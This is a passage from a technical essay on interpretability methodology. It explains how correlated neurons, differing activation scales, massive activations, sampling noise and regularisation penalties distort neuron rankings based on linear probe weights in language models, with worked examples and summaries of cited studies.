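| 0.5 | 59.9% | 2.89 | −2.11 | 75.1% |
| 0.0 | 50.0% | 5.26 | −4.74 | 87.4% |

When neuron 2's mean difference is 0.9, its weight is zero even though it is nearly as informative as neuron 1, because that is the difference we would predict from neuron 1 alone. Below 0.9, the weight grows in magnitude as neuron 2 becomes less informative on its own. The sign is also misleading, since at 0.8 neuron 2 is more active on plural nouns but has a negative weight.

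An uninformative neuron can outrank informative ones when there are three neurons, though not when there are only two of equal variance. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 both have a mean difference of 1, neuron 3 has a mean difference of 0, and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. The weights are 3.57, 3.57 and −6.43. Neuron 3 ranks first because the signal is split between neurons 1 and 2, while neuron 3 alone cancels the noise in both. Adding neuron 3 raises accuracy from 70% to 91%.

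Whether such a weight is an error depends on what "important" means. Neuron 3 is informative given the other two, and the probe relies on it, so it belongs in a small set of neurons chosen to predict number. But if a researcher looked up the words that activate neuron 3 most strongly, as Dalvi and colleagues did for some of their neurons, they would find no tendency towards singular or plural nouns.

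### Duplicates and near-duplicates

If neuron 2 is an exact copy of neuron 1, then w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ = (w₁ + w₂)h₁, and the data determine only the sum of the weights. When the best sum is 1, the pairs (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (30, −29) give identical predictions. The matrix S has no inverse, so the formula for the ideal weights does not apply, and the penalty determines how the weight is split between the two neurons.

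This can happen even when no two neurons are alike. Each BERT layer ends with a normalisation step, which subtracts the average of a token's 768 numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a fixed scale and shift to each neuron. After the subtraction the numbers sum to zero, so each final activation can be calculated from the other 767 and adds no information to them. Without a penalty, a researcher could take any constant, divide it by each neuron's scale, add the result to that neuron's weight, and adjust the probe's constant term to match. The predictions would stay the same, but the ranking could change.

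With near-copies, S has an inverse, but a finite sample gives poor estimates of the individual weights. In linear regression, the sampling variance of a weight is proportional to the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a neuron's variance that the other neurons predict. If two neurons have a correlation of 0.99, R² is 0.98 and the factor is about 50, so the standard error is about seven times what it would be without the correlation. The effect is similar in logistic regression.

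If both of these neurons have a mean difference of 1, their ideal weights are 0.50 each. With 1,000 training nouns, the standard error of each weight is about 0.5, but the standard error of their sum is about 0.08. One sample of nouns might give weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another −0.1 and 1.1. Probes trained on these two samples would make nearly the same predictions but rank the neurons differently.

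More data reduces this error, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. It doesn't remove dilution or noise cancelling, because the weights in those examples are already ideal.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had already run into this problem in brain imaging, where they train linear classifiers to predict what a person is doing from electrode or scanner measurements. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call the weights of such a classifier an extraction filter, which specifies how to combine the measurement channels to recover a signal. They distinguish it from the activation pattern, which specifies how strongly the signal appears in each channel. The filter w estimates the signal s from the channels x as ŝ = wᵀx, while the pattern a relates the channels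 to the signal by x = as + noise.

A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else, and a channel can have a large weight for either reason. Haufe and colleagues argue that a device decoding brain activity for a paralysed patient needs a good filter, whereas a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern. A surgeon who relied on the weights could remove the wrong tissue.

They prove that every linear filter has exactly one corresponding pattern, provided the leftover noise is uncorrelated with the estimated signal. For a single signal, the pattern is proportional to the covariance matrix times the weights. Each entry of that product is the covariance between one channel and the classifier's output, so it is easy to compute.

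For the pair of neurons with weights 5.26 and −4.74, the calculation is:

- Neuron 1: 5.26 − 0.9 × 4.74 = 1
- Neuron 2: 0.9 × 5.26 − 4.74 = 0

The transformation removes the spurious importance of neuron 2. It also reverses the dilution, because each of the ten correlated neurons gets 9.1 × 0.11 = 1 and each weak one stays at 0.2. (Strictly, the covariance should cover all nouns together rather than nouns with the same label. In this model, that multiplies every entry by the same constant.)

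Haufe and colleagues also tested the transformation on simulated 64-channel recordings, where they knew the true pattern. The data were 10% signal, 60% a distractor that overlapped with it, and 30% other noise. Over 100 datasets, the weights had an average correlation with the true pattern of 0.44 with no penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. For the transformed patterns, the average was 0.96 to 0.99. The weights also varied more between datasets than the transformed patterns did, but every classifier consistently gave large weights to a group of channels that contained only the distractor, and a stability test would not have caught this error.

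Haufe and colleagues conclude that penalties don't make weights interpretable. Their results are slightly more favourable to penalties than that, since the L2 penalty closed more than half of the gap between the unpenalised weights and the patterns. The simulation also contained six times as much distractor as signal, and weights are likely to do badly under those conditions.

However, the transformation can make the probe redundant. For the ideal weights, S times S⁻¹d is d, the difference between the two averages, which the mean-difference ranking calculates without training anything. Haufe and colleagues point out this equivalence. It holds exactly for least-squares classifiers, but only approximately once the training involves a penalty or a different loss, as in logistic regression.

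Patterns are also a poor guide to choosing a set of neurons. In the 20-neuron example, the top ten by pattern are the ten near-copies, which allow 70.0% accuracy, compared with 72.1% for the best ten. In the noise-cancelling example, a researcher who kept only neurons with a non-zero pattern would drop neuron 2, which raises accuracy from 69% to 87%.

Patterns also cannot separate properties that occur together. If the plural nouns in a corpus were mostly subjects and the singular ones mostly objects, neurons that respond to subjects would have large pattern values for number. Haufe and colleagues note that most methods have this weakness, but that weights can also be large on channels unrelated to any process of interest. Because noise left in the classifier's output will show up in the pattern, they suggest checking the classifier's accuracy before interpreting the pattern.

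### Patterns in artificial networks

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the distinction to networks that classify images. They studied concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that point from images without a concept to images with it. The direction usually comes from the weights of a linear classifier, but Pahde and colleagues used the pattern instead. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is again the difference between two averages.

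Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to some photographs of skin lesions to create a concept they could control. They compared the network's activations on the same image with and without the timestamp, and treated the change as the true direction of the concept. Across all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image network, the pattern was closer to this direction than the classifier's weights were, but the weights better separated images with timestamps from those without. On inspection, the neurons with the largest entries in the pattern responded to timestamps, while those with the largest weights included some that responded to unrelated features.

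The comparison of directions favours the pattern by design, because both the pattern and the true direction are differences between activations with and without the concept. A further experiment is less open to this objection. Pahde and colleagues took a network that had learned to use the timestamp as a shortcut for diagnosing melanoma, and retrained it with a penalty on using a chosen direction. Before retraining, an estimated 62% of the relevance for its predictions fell on the timestamp, according to an attribution method. This share fell to 54% when they penalised the direction from logistic regression and to 26% when they penalised the pattern. The differences were much smaller in two other networks.

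Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier weights for detecting whether a concept is present. They studied directions across a whole layer, so their results support the argument about weights but do not directly test a neuron ranking in a language model.

### How correlated are neurons in language models?

The size of these effects depends on how strongly neurons correlate, which varies a great deal between networks. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) used a set of yes/no questions to count pairs of neurons with an absolute correlation of at least 0.8 within the first, middle and last feed-forward layers of two language models. At full precision, Microsoft's Phi-2 had 907,352 such pairs and Meta's Llama-2-7B had 21,644. Given the width of the layers, each neuron in them had an average of about 59 strongly correlated partners in Phi-2 and 1.3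 in Llama-2-7B.

The average for Phi-2 may make collinearity look worse than it is for a typical neuron. Singh and Sajjad also found that about 21% of the units in its first layer stayed close to zero on every input, and some of the correlated pairs may come from these units.

Counting highly correlated pairs can understate collinearity. If one neuron is the sum of 25 independent neurons with equal variance, its correlation with each of them is only 0.2, but together they predict it perfectly. How precisely the data determine a neuron's weight depends on how well the other neurons jointly predict that neuron, so a probe can have badly determined weights in a layer with no highly correlated pairs.

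Older evidence suggests that many neurons in BERT and XLNet are redundant. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) clustered neurons by their correlations and kept one randomly chosen neuron from each cluster. At one clustering setting, this removed 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's with no loss of average accuracy. Most clusters contained neurons from the same layer or neighbouring ones. The result is less decisive than it looks, because random sets of BERT's neurons also did nearly as well as the full network in Durrani and colleagues' retraining tests. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) describes neurons in the last layer as highly correlated.

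Dilution depends most on the correlations among neurons that encode the same property. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports these correlations for neurons selective for semantic roles, such as who did something and to whom. The average correlation was about 0.24 between neurons selective for the same role and about 0.10 between neurons selective for different roles.

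Dilution also depends on the size of the group, so even a correlation of 0.24 can matter. If 100 neurons each had a mean difference of 1 and correlations of 0.24 among words with the same label, each would have a weight of only 0.04, and an independent neuron with a mean difference of 0.05 would outrank them all.

The published figure covers all the words together, but the ideal weights depend on correlations among words with the same label, and the difference is large enough to change the conclusion. Two neurons that each have a mean difference of 1 rise and fall together across a corpus because both respond to the label. Even if they were independent among words with the same label, and the two labels were equally common, their overall correlation would be 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.20. Most of the measured 0.24 could therefore come from this shared response, which causes no dilution. Subtracting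 each label's average activation before computing the correlations would show whether it does.

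## Variance: the scale of a neuron and the noise in its weight

Every neuron in the collinearity examples had a variance of 1 among nouns with the same label. Real neurons vary by different amounts, which is probably what Torroba Hennigen and colleagues mean by "variance" in their objection, though they don't define the word. The weights also have a variance, because a probe trained on a different sample of nouns would have different weights. Rescaling the neurons deals with the first kind of variance, but dealing with the second requires more data or repeated training.

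### How units change a weight

If a researcher multiplies all of one neuron's activations by c before training the probe without a penalty, the neuron's weight will be 1/c times what it would otherwise have been. The product of weight and activation stays the same, and so does every prediction. Similarly, when someone predicts shoe size from height, the coefficient for height in metres is 100 times the coefficient for height in centimetres, and the predictions are identical.

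The ranking can change, however, because it uses the weight without the activation. For independent neurons, the ideal weight reduces to the mean difference divided by the variance. The accuracy of a neuron alone depends instead on the mean difference divided by the standard deviation. The next table gives both ratios for three independent neurons, again with equal numbers of singular and plural nouns.

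| Neuron | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Weight | Weight × standard deviation | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 84% |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% |
| C | 30 | 60 | 0.008 | 0.5 | 60% |

Ranking by weight puts B first, although A predicts number far better. If A's activations were a tenth as large, its weight would be 2 and it would rank first, though it would predict number only as well as before.

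Probe weights favour neurons with small activations, but the mean-difference ranking has the opposite bias. Antverg and Belinkov score each neuron by summing the absolute differences between the labels' average activations. They don't divide by the standard deviation, so multiplying a neuron's activations by ten multiplies its score by ten. This ranking puts neuron C first because its activations are large, even though it is no better than B at predicting the label.

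### Standardising the activations

The usual fix is to standardise each neuron before training, by subtracting its mean over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. One unit then means one standard deviation for every neuron. Without a penalty, multiplying each weight by its neuron's standard deviation after training gives the same result, as in the table's fifth column. With a penalty, the two methods are no longer equivalent, because the penalty acts on the weights in the units used for training.

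The table uses the standard deviation among nouns with the same label, whereas standardising normally uses the standard deviation across all the nouns. The standard deviation across all the nouns is larger for an informative neuron, because the gap between the labels' means adds to the spread. For A it is 14.1 instead of 10, so A's standardised weight is 2.8, while B's is still about 0.5. For independent neurons, the choice of standard deviation never changes the order.

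Standardising doesn't remove collinearity, because it rescales each neuron separately and leaves the correlations between neurons unchanged. In the earlier example with 20 neurons, it would raise the weights of the ten correlated neurons only from 0.11 to 0.12, so they would still rank below the ten weak ones. The neuron that carried no information but cancelled the noise in two others would still rank first.

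The rule that weights shrink as activations grow also depends on training until the weights converge. If the weights start at zero, one step of plain gradient descent makes each weight proportional to its neuron's mean difference, so a tenfold increase in scale makes the weight ten times larger. Stopping training early can therefore favour neurons with large activations, and standardising helps with this too.

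### Did Dalvi and colleagues standardise?

Dalvi and colleagues describe no such step in their original experiments, and they trained the probe on the activations as the network produced them. The danger is smaller for an LSTM than for a transformer, because each LSTM output is the product of a gate between 0 and 1 and a value between −1 and 1, so no neuron can have a standard deviation above 1. Some neurons could still vary much less than others. If two independent neurons were equally informative but had standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05, their weights would differ by a factor of ten.

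The group also released NeuroX, a software toolkit for analysing neurons. *NeuroX* (2018) lists variance as a way of ranking neurons, separate from ranking by probe weights. *Interpreting Arabic Transformer Models* (2022) used the toolkit's probe and "additionally" standardised the activations to get a better ranking. The word "additionally" suggests that standardising was an extra step that users had to choose for themselves.

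The argument for standardising activations came partly from the method's developers. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (Sajjad, Alam and colleagues, 2021), which Dalvi co-wrote, compared the variance of activations across the layers of BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and GPT-2. The variance differed from layer to layer, particularly in the first and last layers, and was too large in GPT-2's middle layers to fit on the same chart as the rest. In a preliminary experiment on individual neurons, standardising gave BERT's last layer a substantial share of the top neurons for part of speech.

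This matters for any probe that covers all of a network's layers at once, like the one in Durrani and colleagues' experiments on pre-trained transformers. If the layers have different scales and nobody has standardised them, a layer can supply many of the top neurons just because its activations are small. The experiment shows that standardising changes the ranking, but not that it improves it. To find out, a researcher would have to retrain probes on the top neurons from both rankings. Even so, Sajjad and colleagues, again including Dalvi, accept in a later survey that differences in variance are a problem for neuron probing, especially with linear classifiers, and recommend standardising, so the two sides largely agree on this part of the objection.

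Dalvi and colleagues' experiments on translation networks are evidence against using variance as a measure of importance. They ranked neurons by variance and, separately, by how closely each one matched a neuron in other networks trained for the same task. Setting the top neurons to zero damaged the translations less with the variance ranking. This weakens one possible argument for keeping the raw units, which is that a network makes a neuron's activations large because later layers need them.

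### Very large activations in transformers

Neurons in a transformer can differ enormously in scale. Researchers call a neuron with unusually large activations an outlier dimension, and they call the most extreme values massive activations. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that massive activations are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical magnitude within a layer.

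The broadest recent measurements come from Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*. They ran 5,000 text samples, about 19.5 million tokens, through 24 versions of models from eight open families and recorded the largest activations. In 20 of the 24, they found at least one activation that was above 100 in absolute value and more than 1,000 times the median for the same token, a criterion that Sun and colleagues had proposed in 2024. Some of the results were:

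| Model | Largest activation | Median absolute activation for that token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,200 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,600 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 570 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 2.20 | 55 |

The last three models fail the criterion, but even in the mildest case one neuron peaks at 55 times the median. Chen and colleagues repeated the measurements on random subsets of 1,000 samples for four of the models, and the peaks varied by about 10% at most, so they don't come from a few odd sentences. In 22 of the 24 models, the largest activation was in the residual stream, which probes usually read.

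Chen and colleagues found that peak activations differed by nearly four orders of magnitude even between models with similar numbers of parameters. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than comparable models without this design. Peaks can also grow during training. In Ling-mini, the largest activation rose from 7,648 to 10,240 between the earliest and latest versions they measured.

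*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a probing study, also found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 at most in Llama-3-8B and one of the OLMo models. In models with large activations in their middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50–90% of the variance at those depths, whereas it took hundreds of directions to reach the same share in models without them.

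It isn't clear whether future networks will have such outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether outliers arise because the residual stream serves too many purposes, by giving models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their output. The outliers reappeared in that channel. But *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes work by Park and colleagues, who replaced Adam, the standard training algorithm, with one that doesn't favour particular coordinates. Their model, with 1.4 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, didn't develop the usual outliers. The two results are compatible, because the first experiment changed the architecture and the second changed the training algorithm. The second result suggests that the usual outliers come partly from the training algorithm, and that training can therefore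 give some coordinates of the residual stream a special status that the architecture doesn't.

An outlier's effect on a weight depends on which words it appears on. If a neuron's activation is large but identical for every noun, it carries no information about grammatical number, and the probe's constant can absorb it. If the activation is large and varies widely from noun to noun, the neuron gets a tiny weight even when it is informative. For example, a neuron with a mean difference of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000 would be as good a predictor as neuron A but have a weight of 0.002.

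Massive activations often occur only on the first token of a text, which creates a different problem if the dataset includes some first words. For example, a neuron with a mean difference of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, centred on zero, has a best weight of 1. But suppose one noun in 1,000 has an activation of 10,000, and half of these nouns are singular and half plural. With a weight of 1, the probe would give all of them a probability of almost 1 of being plural, and the singular half would greatly reduce the log-likelihood. In a probe on this neuron alone, the best weight falls to about 0.00001.

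Standardising does not restore it. The rare values raise the neuron's standard deviation from about 1 to about 316, so the standardised weight is still only 0.003. Here the researcher would have to leave out the first tokens or cap the extreme values before standardising.

### Noise in the weights

Even when all the neurons have the same scale, their weights are noisy because the probe estimates them from a limited number of words. If a neuron is independent of the others and has a standard deviation of 1, and the probe's predictions stay fairly close to 50%, the standard error of its weight is about 2/√N, where N is the number of training words. Correlation with other neurons increases the standard error.

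The next table shows how often the weaker neuron would rank first in a probe on two such neurons with ideal weights of 0.10 and 0.08.

| Training words | Standard error of each weight | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 24% |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 1% |

With 1,000 words, the order is not much better than chance. Swapping two neurons this similar does little harm, but the same noise can also bring useless neurons into the top of the ranking. Because the ranking uses absolute values, an error in either direction makes a useless neuron look more important. With 20,000 words, the standard error is 0.014, and the largest of 700 weights that should all be zero will typically be close to 0.05. A neuron with that weight would rank above a useful one with a weight of 0.04.

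The effective amount of data can also be smaller than the number of words. If the same noun appears 500 times in a corpus, its activations will be similar each time and its label will usually be the same, so the 500 rows provide much less information for fitting the probe than 500 different nouns would.

### Testing whether a ranking repeats

A bootstrap test estimates this noise from a single dataset. The researcher draws a new training set of the same size by sampling rows at random with replacement, trains a probe on it and records the 100 top-ranked neurons. After doing this 100 times, they calculate the average number of neurons shared by two lists, across all pairs.

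Drawing single tokens would put copies of the same noun into nearly every bootstrap sample and make the ranking look too stable. It is safer to draw whole sentences, and safer still to draw distinct nouns with all their occurrences. The bootstrap can also make the ranking look too unstable, because each sample contains only about 63% of the original rows, and a probe with 768 inputs may overfit more when it has fewer distinct rows to learn from.

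A seed test keeps the data fixed and changes the random numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has only one best set of weights, so every run should end there and give the same ranking. If rankings differ between seeds, training has stopped too early. Agreement between seeds therefore checks the training procedure, but does not measure how the ranking would change if the probe were trained on other words.

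Either test needs a baseline, since two lists will share some neurons by chance. If someone picks two sets of 100 neurons at random from 768, each neuron in the first set has a 100/768 chance of being in the second, so the expected overlap is 100 × 100/768, or about 13. Two random sets will seldom share more than 20. Antverg and Belinkov derive the same expected overlap by counting the possible selections, along with 1.69 for three random sets.

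The baseline rises quickly with the size of the sets.

| Neurons in each set (of 768) | Expected overlap | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 1% |
| 50 | 3.3 | 7% |
| 100 | 13 | 13% |
| 400 | 208 | 52% |

An overlap of 50% would be strong evidence of stability for the top ten, but slightly worse than chance for the top 400. One correction is to subtract the overlap expected by chance from both the observed overlap and the largest possible overlap, then divide the first result by the second. For two top-100 lists with 70 neurons in common, the corrected score is (70 − 13)/(100 − 13), or 0.66.

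Antverg and Belinkov used the mean-difference ranking on multilingual BERT to find the top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and in French, and 70 neurons were in both lists. Across languages, this ranking was more consistent than the weight-based one, and the Gaussian probe's ranking was rarely consistent. They suggest that the network uses some of the same neurons for a property in several languages. The comparison doesn't test a ranking's stability, because the network could really use different neurons for different languages. Scale could also account for some of the overlap. A neuron with large activations in every language will tend to have large mean differences in all of them, and so will appear in many of the lists even if it isn't especially informative. Repeating the comparison with standardised activations would separate the effect of scale from the shared use of neurons.

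### How much probes vary in practice

Dalvi and colleagues don't report how their ranking changes across samples or seeds. The closest evidence comes from experiments on probe accuracy and the direction of probe weight vectors, neither of which directly measures the order of the neurons.

A probe's accuracy can be very stable across random seeds. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained probes to read the board state from a network that had learned to predict Othello moves. Over 100 seeds, the linear probes' error rates had standard deviations of less than 0.1 percentage points. By contrast, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained 100 seeds of each probe, kept the one with the lowest validation loss, and identified the choice of seed as the main source of uncertainty in performance. Stable accuracy does not guarantee a stable ranking, because neurons that are near-copies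 of each other can swap places in the ranking without affecting the predictions.

To find the direction of a concept such as "striped", Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, trained a linear classifier to separate a fixed set of striped images from N randomly chosen ones. They proved that, under certain conditions, the variance of the weights from a penalised logistic regression falls in proportion to 1/N.

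They checked this on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text, with N from 10 to 300. For each N, they trained 50 classifiers on different random examples and added up the variances of all the weights. The total fell at roughly the predicted rate in every case, including for BERT. On the tabular data, the difference between the two averages gave the most stable vector for a given amount of computing time, which is a point in favour of the mean-difference ranking.

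These results probably understate the noise in a neuron ranking. Wenkmann and Garreau kept the examples of the concept fixed and varied only the random ones, whereas a different corpus would change both the singular and the plural nouns. The order of the neurons can also stay unstable while the total variance falls. If two neurons have equal ideal weights, their order will be random at any sample size. Wenkmann and Garreau found something similar with a score that counts how many inputs have a positive sensitivity to the concept. Its variance often stopped falling as N grew, which they attribute to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero and keeps changing sign. Averaging the score over several independent runs reduced its variance, and a researcher could likewise average neuron weights over several samples.

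Two bootstrap studies measure how far the whole direction moves under resampling, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two weight vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), 200 resamples gave average similarities to the full-data direction of 0.74 to 0.80 in the first six layers and above 0.80 in the next ten. In *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which probed a model of chemical structures for molecular properties, the median similarity over 100 resamples was close to 1 for nearly every property.

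Two weight vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.80 can still rank neurons quite differently. If the weights of 768 neurons follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the two vectors will share only about 52 of their top 100 neurons. At 0.95 they will share about 75, and at 0.99 about 89. The cosine depends mostly on the largest weights. If a few neurons have much larger weights than the rest, perhaps only because their activations are small, the similarity can be close to 1 while the order of the other neurons changes from sample to sample.

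## Regularisation: how the penalty chooses among equally accurate probes

Changing the penalty on the weights can change how the neurons rank, even when the data, random seed and activation scale stay the same. When neurons are correlated, many sets of weights give almost the same predictions, and the penalty determines which set the probe learns.

### L1, L2 and the elastic net

The L1 term, λ₁Σ|w|, pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with the same force, λ₁, so it can reduce a small weight to exactly zero. The L2 term, λ₂Σw², pulls with a force of 2λ₂|w|, which weakens as the weight shrinks, so it rarely makes a weight exactly zero.

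Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, worked out the exact effect of each penalty in linear regression when the inputs are uncorrelated and have the same scale. L2 divides every weight by 1 + λ₂. L1 reduces the absolute value of every weight by λ₁/2, stopping at zero. The elastic net does the L1 subtraction first and then the L2 division. None of these penalties changes the order of the inputs by absolute weight, except by creating ties at zero.

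Correlated neurons are different because many sets of weights can give nearly the same predictions, and the penalty determines which of them the probe learns. In the earlier example of two exact copies, the weight pairs (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (30, −29) gave identical predictions. Their squared weights, which L2 penalises, add up to 1, 0.5 and 1,741, so L2 gives both copies the same weight. Their absolute weights, which L1 penalises, add up to 1, 1 and 59. L1 therefore rules out (30, −29) but doesn't distinguish between (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and any other pair of non-negative weights that add up to 1.

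When two neurons are near-copies, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other. For example, suppose three neurons each have a variance of 1. Neurons 1 and 2 have mean differences of 1 and 0.95 and a correlation of 0.9 among nouns with the same label. Neuron 3 is independent of them and has a mean difference of 0.8. For simplicity, we assume that training minimises wᵀSw − 2dᵀw plus the penalty, where S is the covariance matrix and d contains the mean differences. Without a penalty, the ideal weights are S⁻¹d, as before.

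| Penalty | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 3, 1, 2 | 74.0% |
| L1 (λ₁ = 1) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 1, 3, 2 | 73.7% |
| L2 (λ₂ = 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 3, 1, 2 | 73.9% |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1, 3, 2 | 73.6% |

The four probes are almost equally accurate, but they disagree about which neuron ranks first. L1 gives neuron 2 no weight, although neuron 2 alone predicts number better than neuron 3 does. Once neuron 1 has a weight, giving neuron 2 one as well would improve the fit too little to offset the added penalty.

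A small change in the data can reverse this choice. If another sample of nouns gave neurons 1 and 2 mean differences of 0.95 and 1, L1 would drop neuron 1, moving it from first place to last. L2 would only reduce its weight from 0.45 to 0.36. About one in five samples of 200 training nouns would put neuron 2 ahead.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved a version of this for linear regression. Their model has a hidden signal, two equally good noisy copies of it, and a slightly weaker independent input. As they relax the L1 penalty, one of the copies receives a weight first, followed by the weaker input. With enough data, each copy is chosen about half the time. The proof requires the hidden signal to be only slightly stronger than the independent input, because a much stronger signal could make both copies worth using.

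### The grouping bound

The elastic net keeps some of L1's zeros while limiting how differently it can treat two similar neurons. Zou and Hastie's grouping bound gives the limit for linear regression. For two inputs with correlation r and weights of the same sign,

|wᵢ − wⱼ| / Σ|y| ≤ (1/λ₂) √(2(1 − r))

where Σ|y| is the sum of the absolute values of the quantity that the regression predicts, after centring. The inputs must be standardised so that each has a mean of zero and a sum of squares of 1.

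The proof starts from the fact that, at the best weights, the pull of the penalty on each weight exactly balances what the model could gain by changing that weight. The gain depends on how closely the input follows the model's remaining errors. For two weights of the same sign, the L1 pulls are equal and cancel when one condition is subtracted from the other, which leaves

wᵢ − wⱼ = (1/λ₂) (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ(remaining errors)

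where xᵢ is the column of values for input i. Near-copies have almost identical columns, so their weights must be close. The square root in the bound is the distance between the two columns, which is 0.45 when the correlation is 0.9 and 0.14 when it is 0.99.

Zhou (2013), in *On grouping effect of elastic net*, showed that the same bound holds when the weights have different signs, and that it can be tightened when the model fits the data well.

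Grouping also worked in simulations. In one, Zou and Hastie created three groups of five near-identical inputs and 25 irrelevant inputs. L1 gave non-zero weights to a median of 11 inputs and the elastic net to a median of 16, compared with the 15 relevant inputs. The elastic net also had a lower median prediction error, at 34.5 compared with 46.6 for L1.

### How far the elastic net answers the collinearity objection

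Dalvi and colleagues included the L2 term partly to deal with correlated neurons, before Torroba Hennigen and colleagues raised their objection. The term is a reasonable way to address the concern that a probe will pick arbitrarily among neurons that are nearly copies of each other.

The elastic net still doesn't make the weights a good measure of each neuron's information. It gives correlated neurons similar weights, but dilution can make all of those weights small, whereas L1 alone would tend to keep one neuron from the group near the top of the ranking. The elastic net also doesn't remove neurons that only cancel noise. In the earlier pair with a correlation of 0.9, where neuron 2 carried no information alone, an L2 penalty of 0.5 on Zou and Hastie's scale would still leave neuron 2 with a weight 60% as large as neuron 1's.

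Grouping also requires a strong enough penalty. On Zou and Hastie's scale, the L2 penalty reduces the difference between two neurons' weights by a fraction λ₂ / (1 − r + λ₂), where r is the correlation between the neurons. When r is 0.99, a λ₂ of 0.5 removes 98% of the difference.

Dalvi and colleagues' value of 0.00001 is not on the same scale. Their printed loss is a sum over all the training words. Even a penalty of 0.01 would be negligible beside such a sum, yet it halved accuracy in their experiments, so their code probably averaged the loss over words. If so, and if the neurons were standardised and the probabilities close to 50%, their penalty would correspond to a λ₂ of about 0.00008 and remove less than 1% of the difference. For raw neurons with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would remove 44%, and more if the probe were confident. Without knowing the scale of the activations, we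 can't tell whether the L2 term grouped the neurons or had almost no effect.

### From joint to individual importance

A strong L2 penalty can undo the dilution. The next table uses the 20-neuron example again, with ten good neurons that are strongly correlated and ten weak independent ones.

| λ₂ | Weight of each good neuron | Weight of each weak neuron | Top ten | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
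| 0 | 0.11 | 0.20 | The weak neurons | 73.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.13 | The weak neurons | 72.8% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.07 | The good neurons | 72.1% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | The good neurons | 71.1% |

When the penalty weight λ₂ rises from 0.5 to 2, the ten highest-ranked neurons and the ten lowest-ranked swap places, while accuracy falls by less than one percentage point.

The swap happens because a strong L2 penalty makes the correlations matter less. As λ₂ grows, each weight becomes proportional to the neuron's own mean difference, regardless of the other neurons, so the ranking approaches the mean-difference ranking. Strengthening the penalty therefore changes what a weight reflects, from what the neuron adds to all the others to how informative it is alone.

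The best penalty for prediction can lie near either end of the range. For prostate cancer data, Zou and Hastie chose a λ₂ of 1,000 by cross-validation, which tests each setting on data held out from training. At that strength, the elastic net gave the same result as a method that ignores correlations. Its prediction error was about 24% lower than with L1 alone, although the test set had only 30 patients.

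### Scale and penalty interact

Without a penalty, larger activations give an independent neuron a smaller weight, but a penalty can reverse this effect. Suppose neuron 1 equals a signal s, neuron 2 equals 10s, and s has a coefficient of 1 in the best prediction. Any weights that satisfy w₁ + 10w₂ = 1 give this prediction.

- L2 minimises w₁² + w₂², which gives w₁ = 1/101 and w₂ = 10/101, or about 0.01 and 0.10.
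- L1 minimises |w₁| + |w₂|, which gives w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.1.

The two neurons contain exactly the same information, but L2 regularisation gives the one with larger activations ten times the weight of the other, and L1 gives it all the weight. A neuron with larger activations needs less weight to produce the same effect, so using it incurs a smaller penalty.

A penalty can also shrink the weight of a neuron that has no copy, because the neuron's activations are small. The next table shows the effect of multiplying an independent neuron's activations by 0.1 or 10, under the same penalties as in the three-neuron example. Before scaling, the neuron has a mean difference and a variance of 1.

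| Penalty | Activations × 0.1 | Unchanged | Activations × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| L1 (λ₁ = 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| L2 (λ₂ = 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

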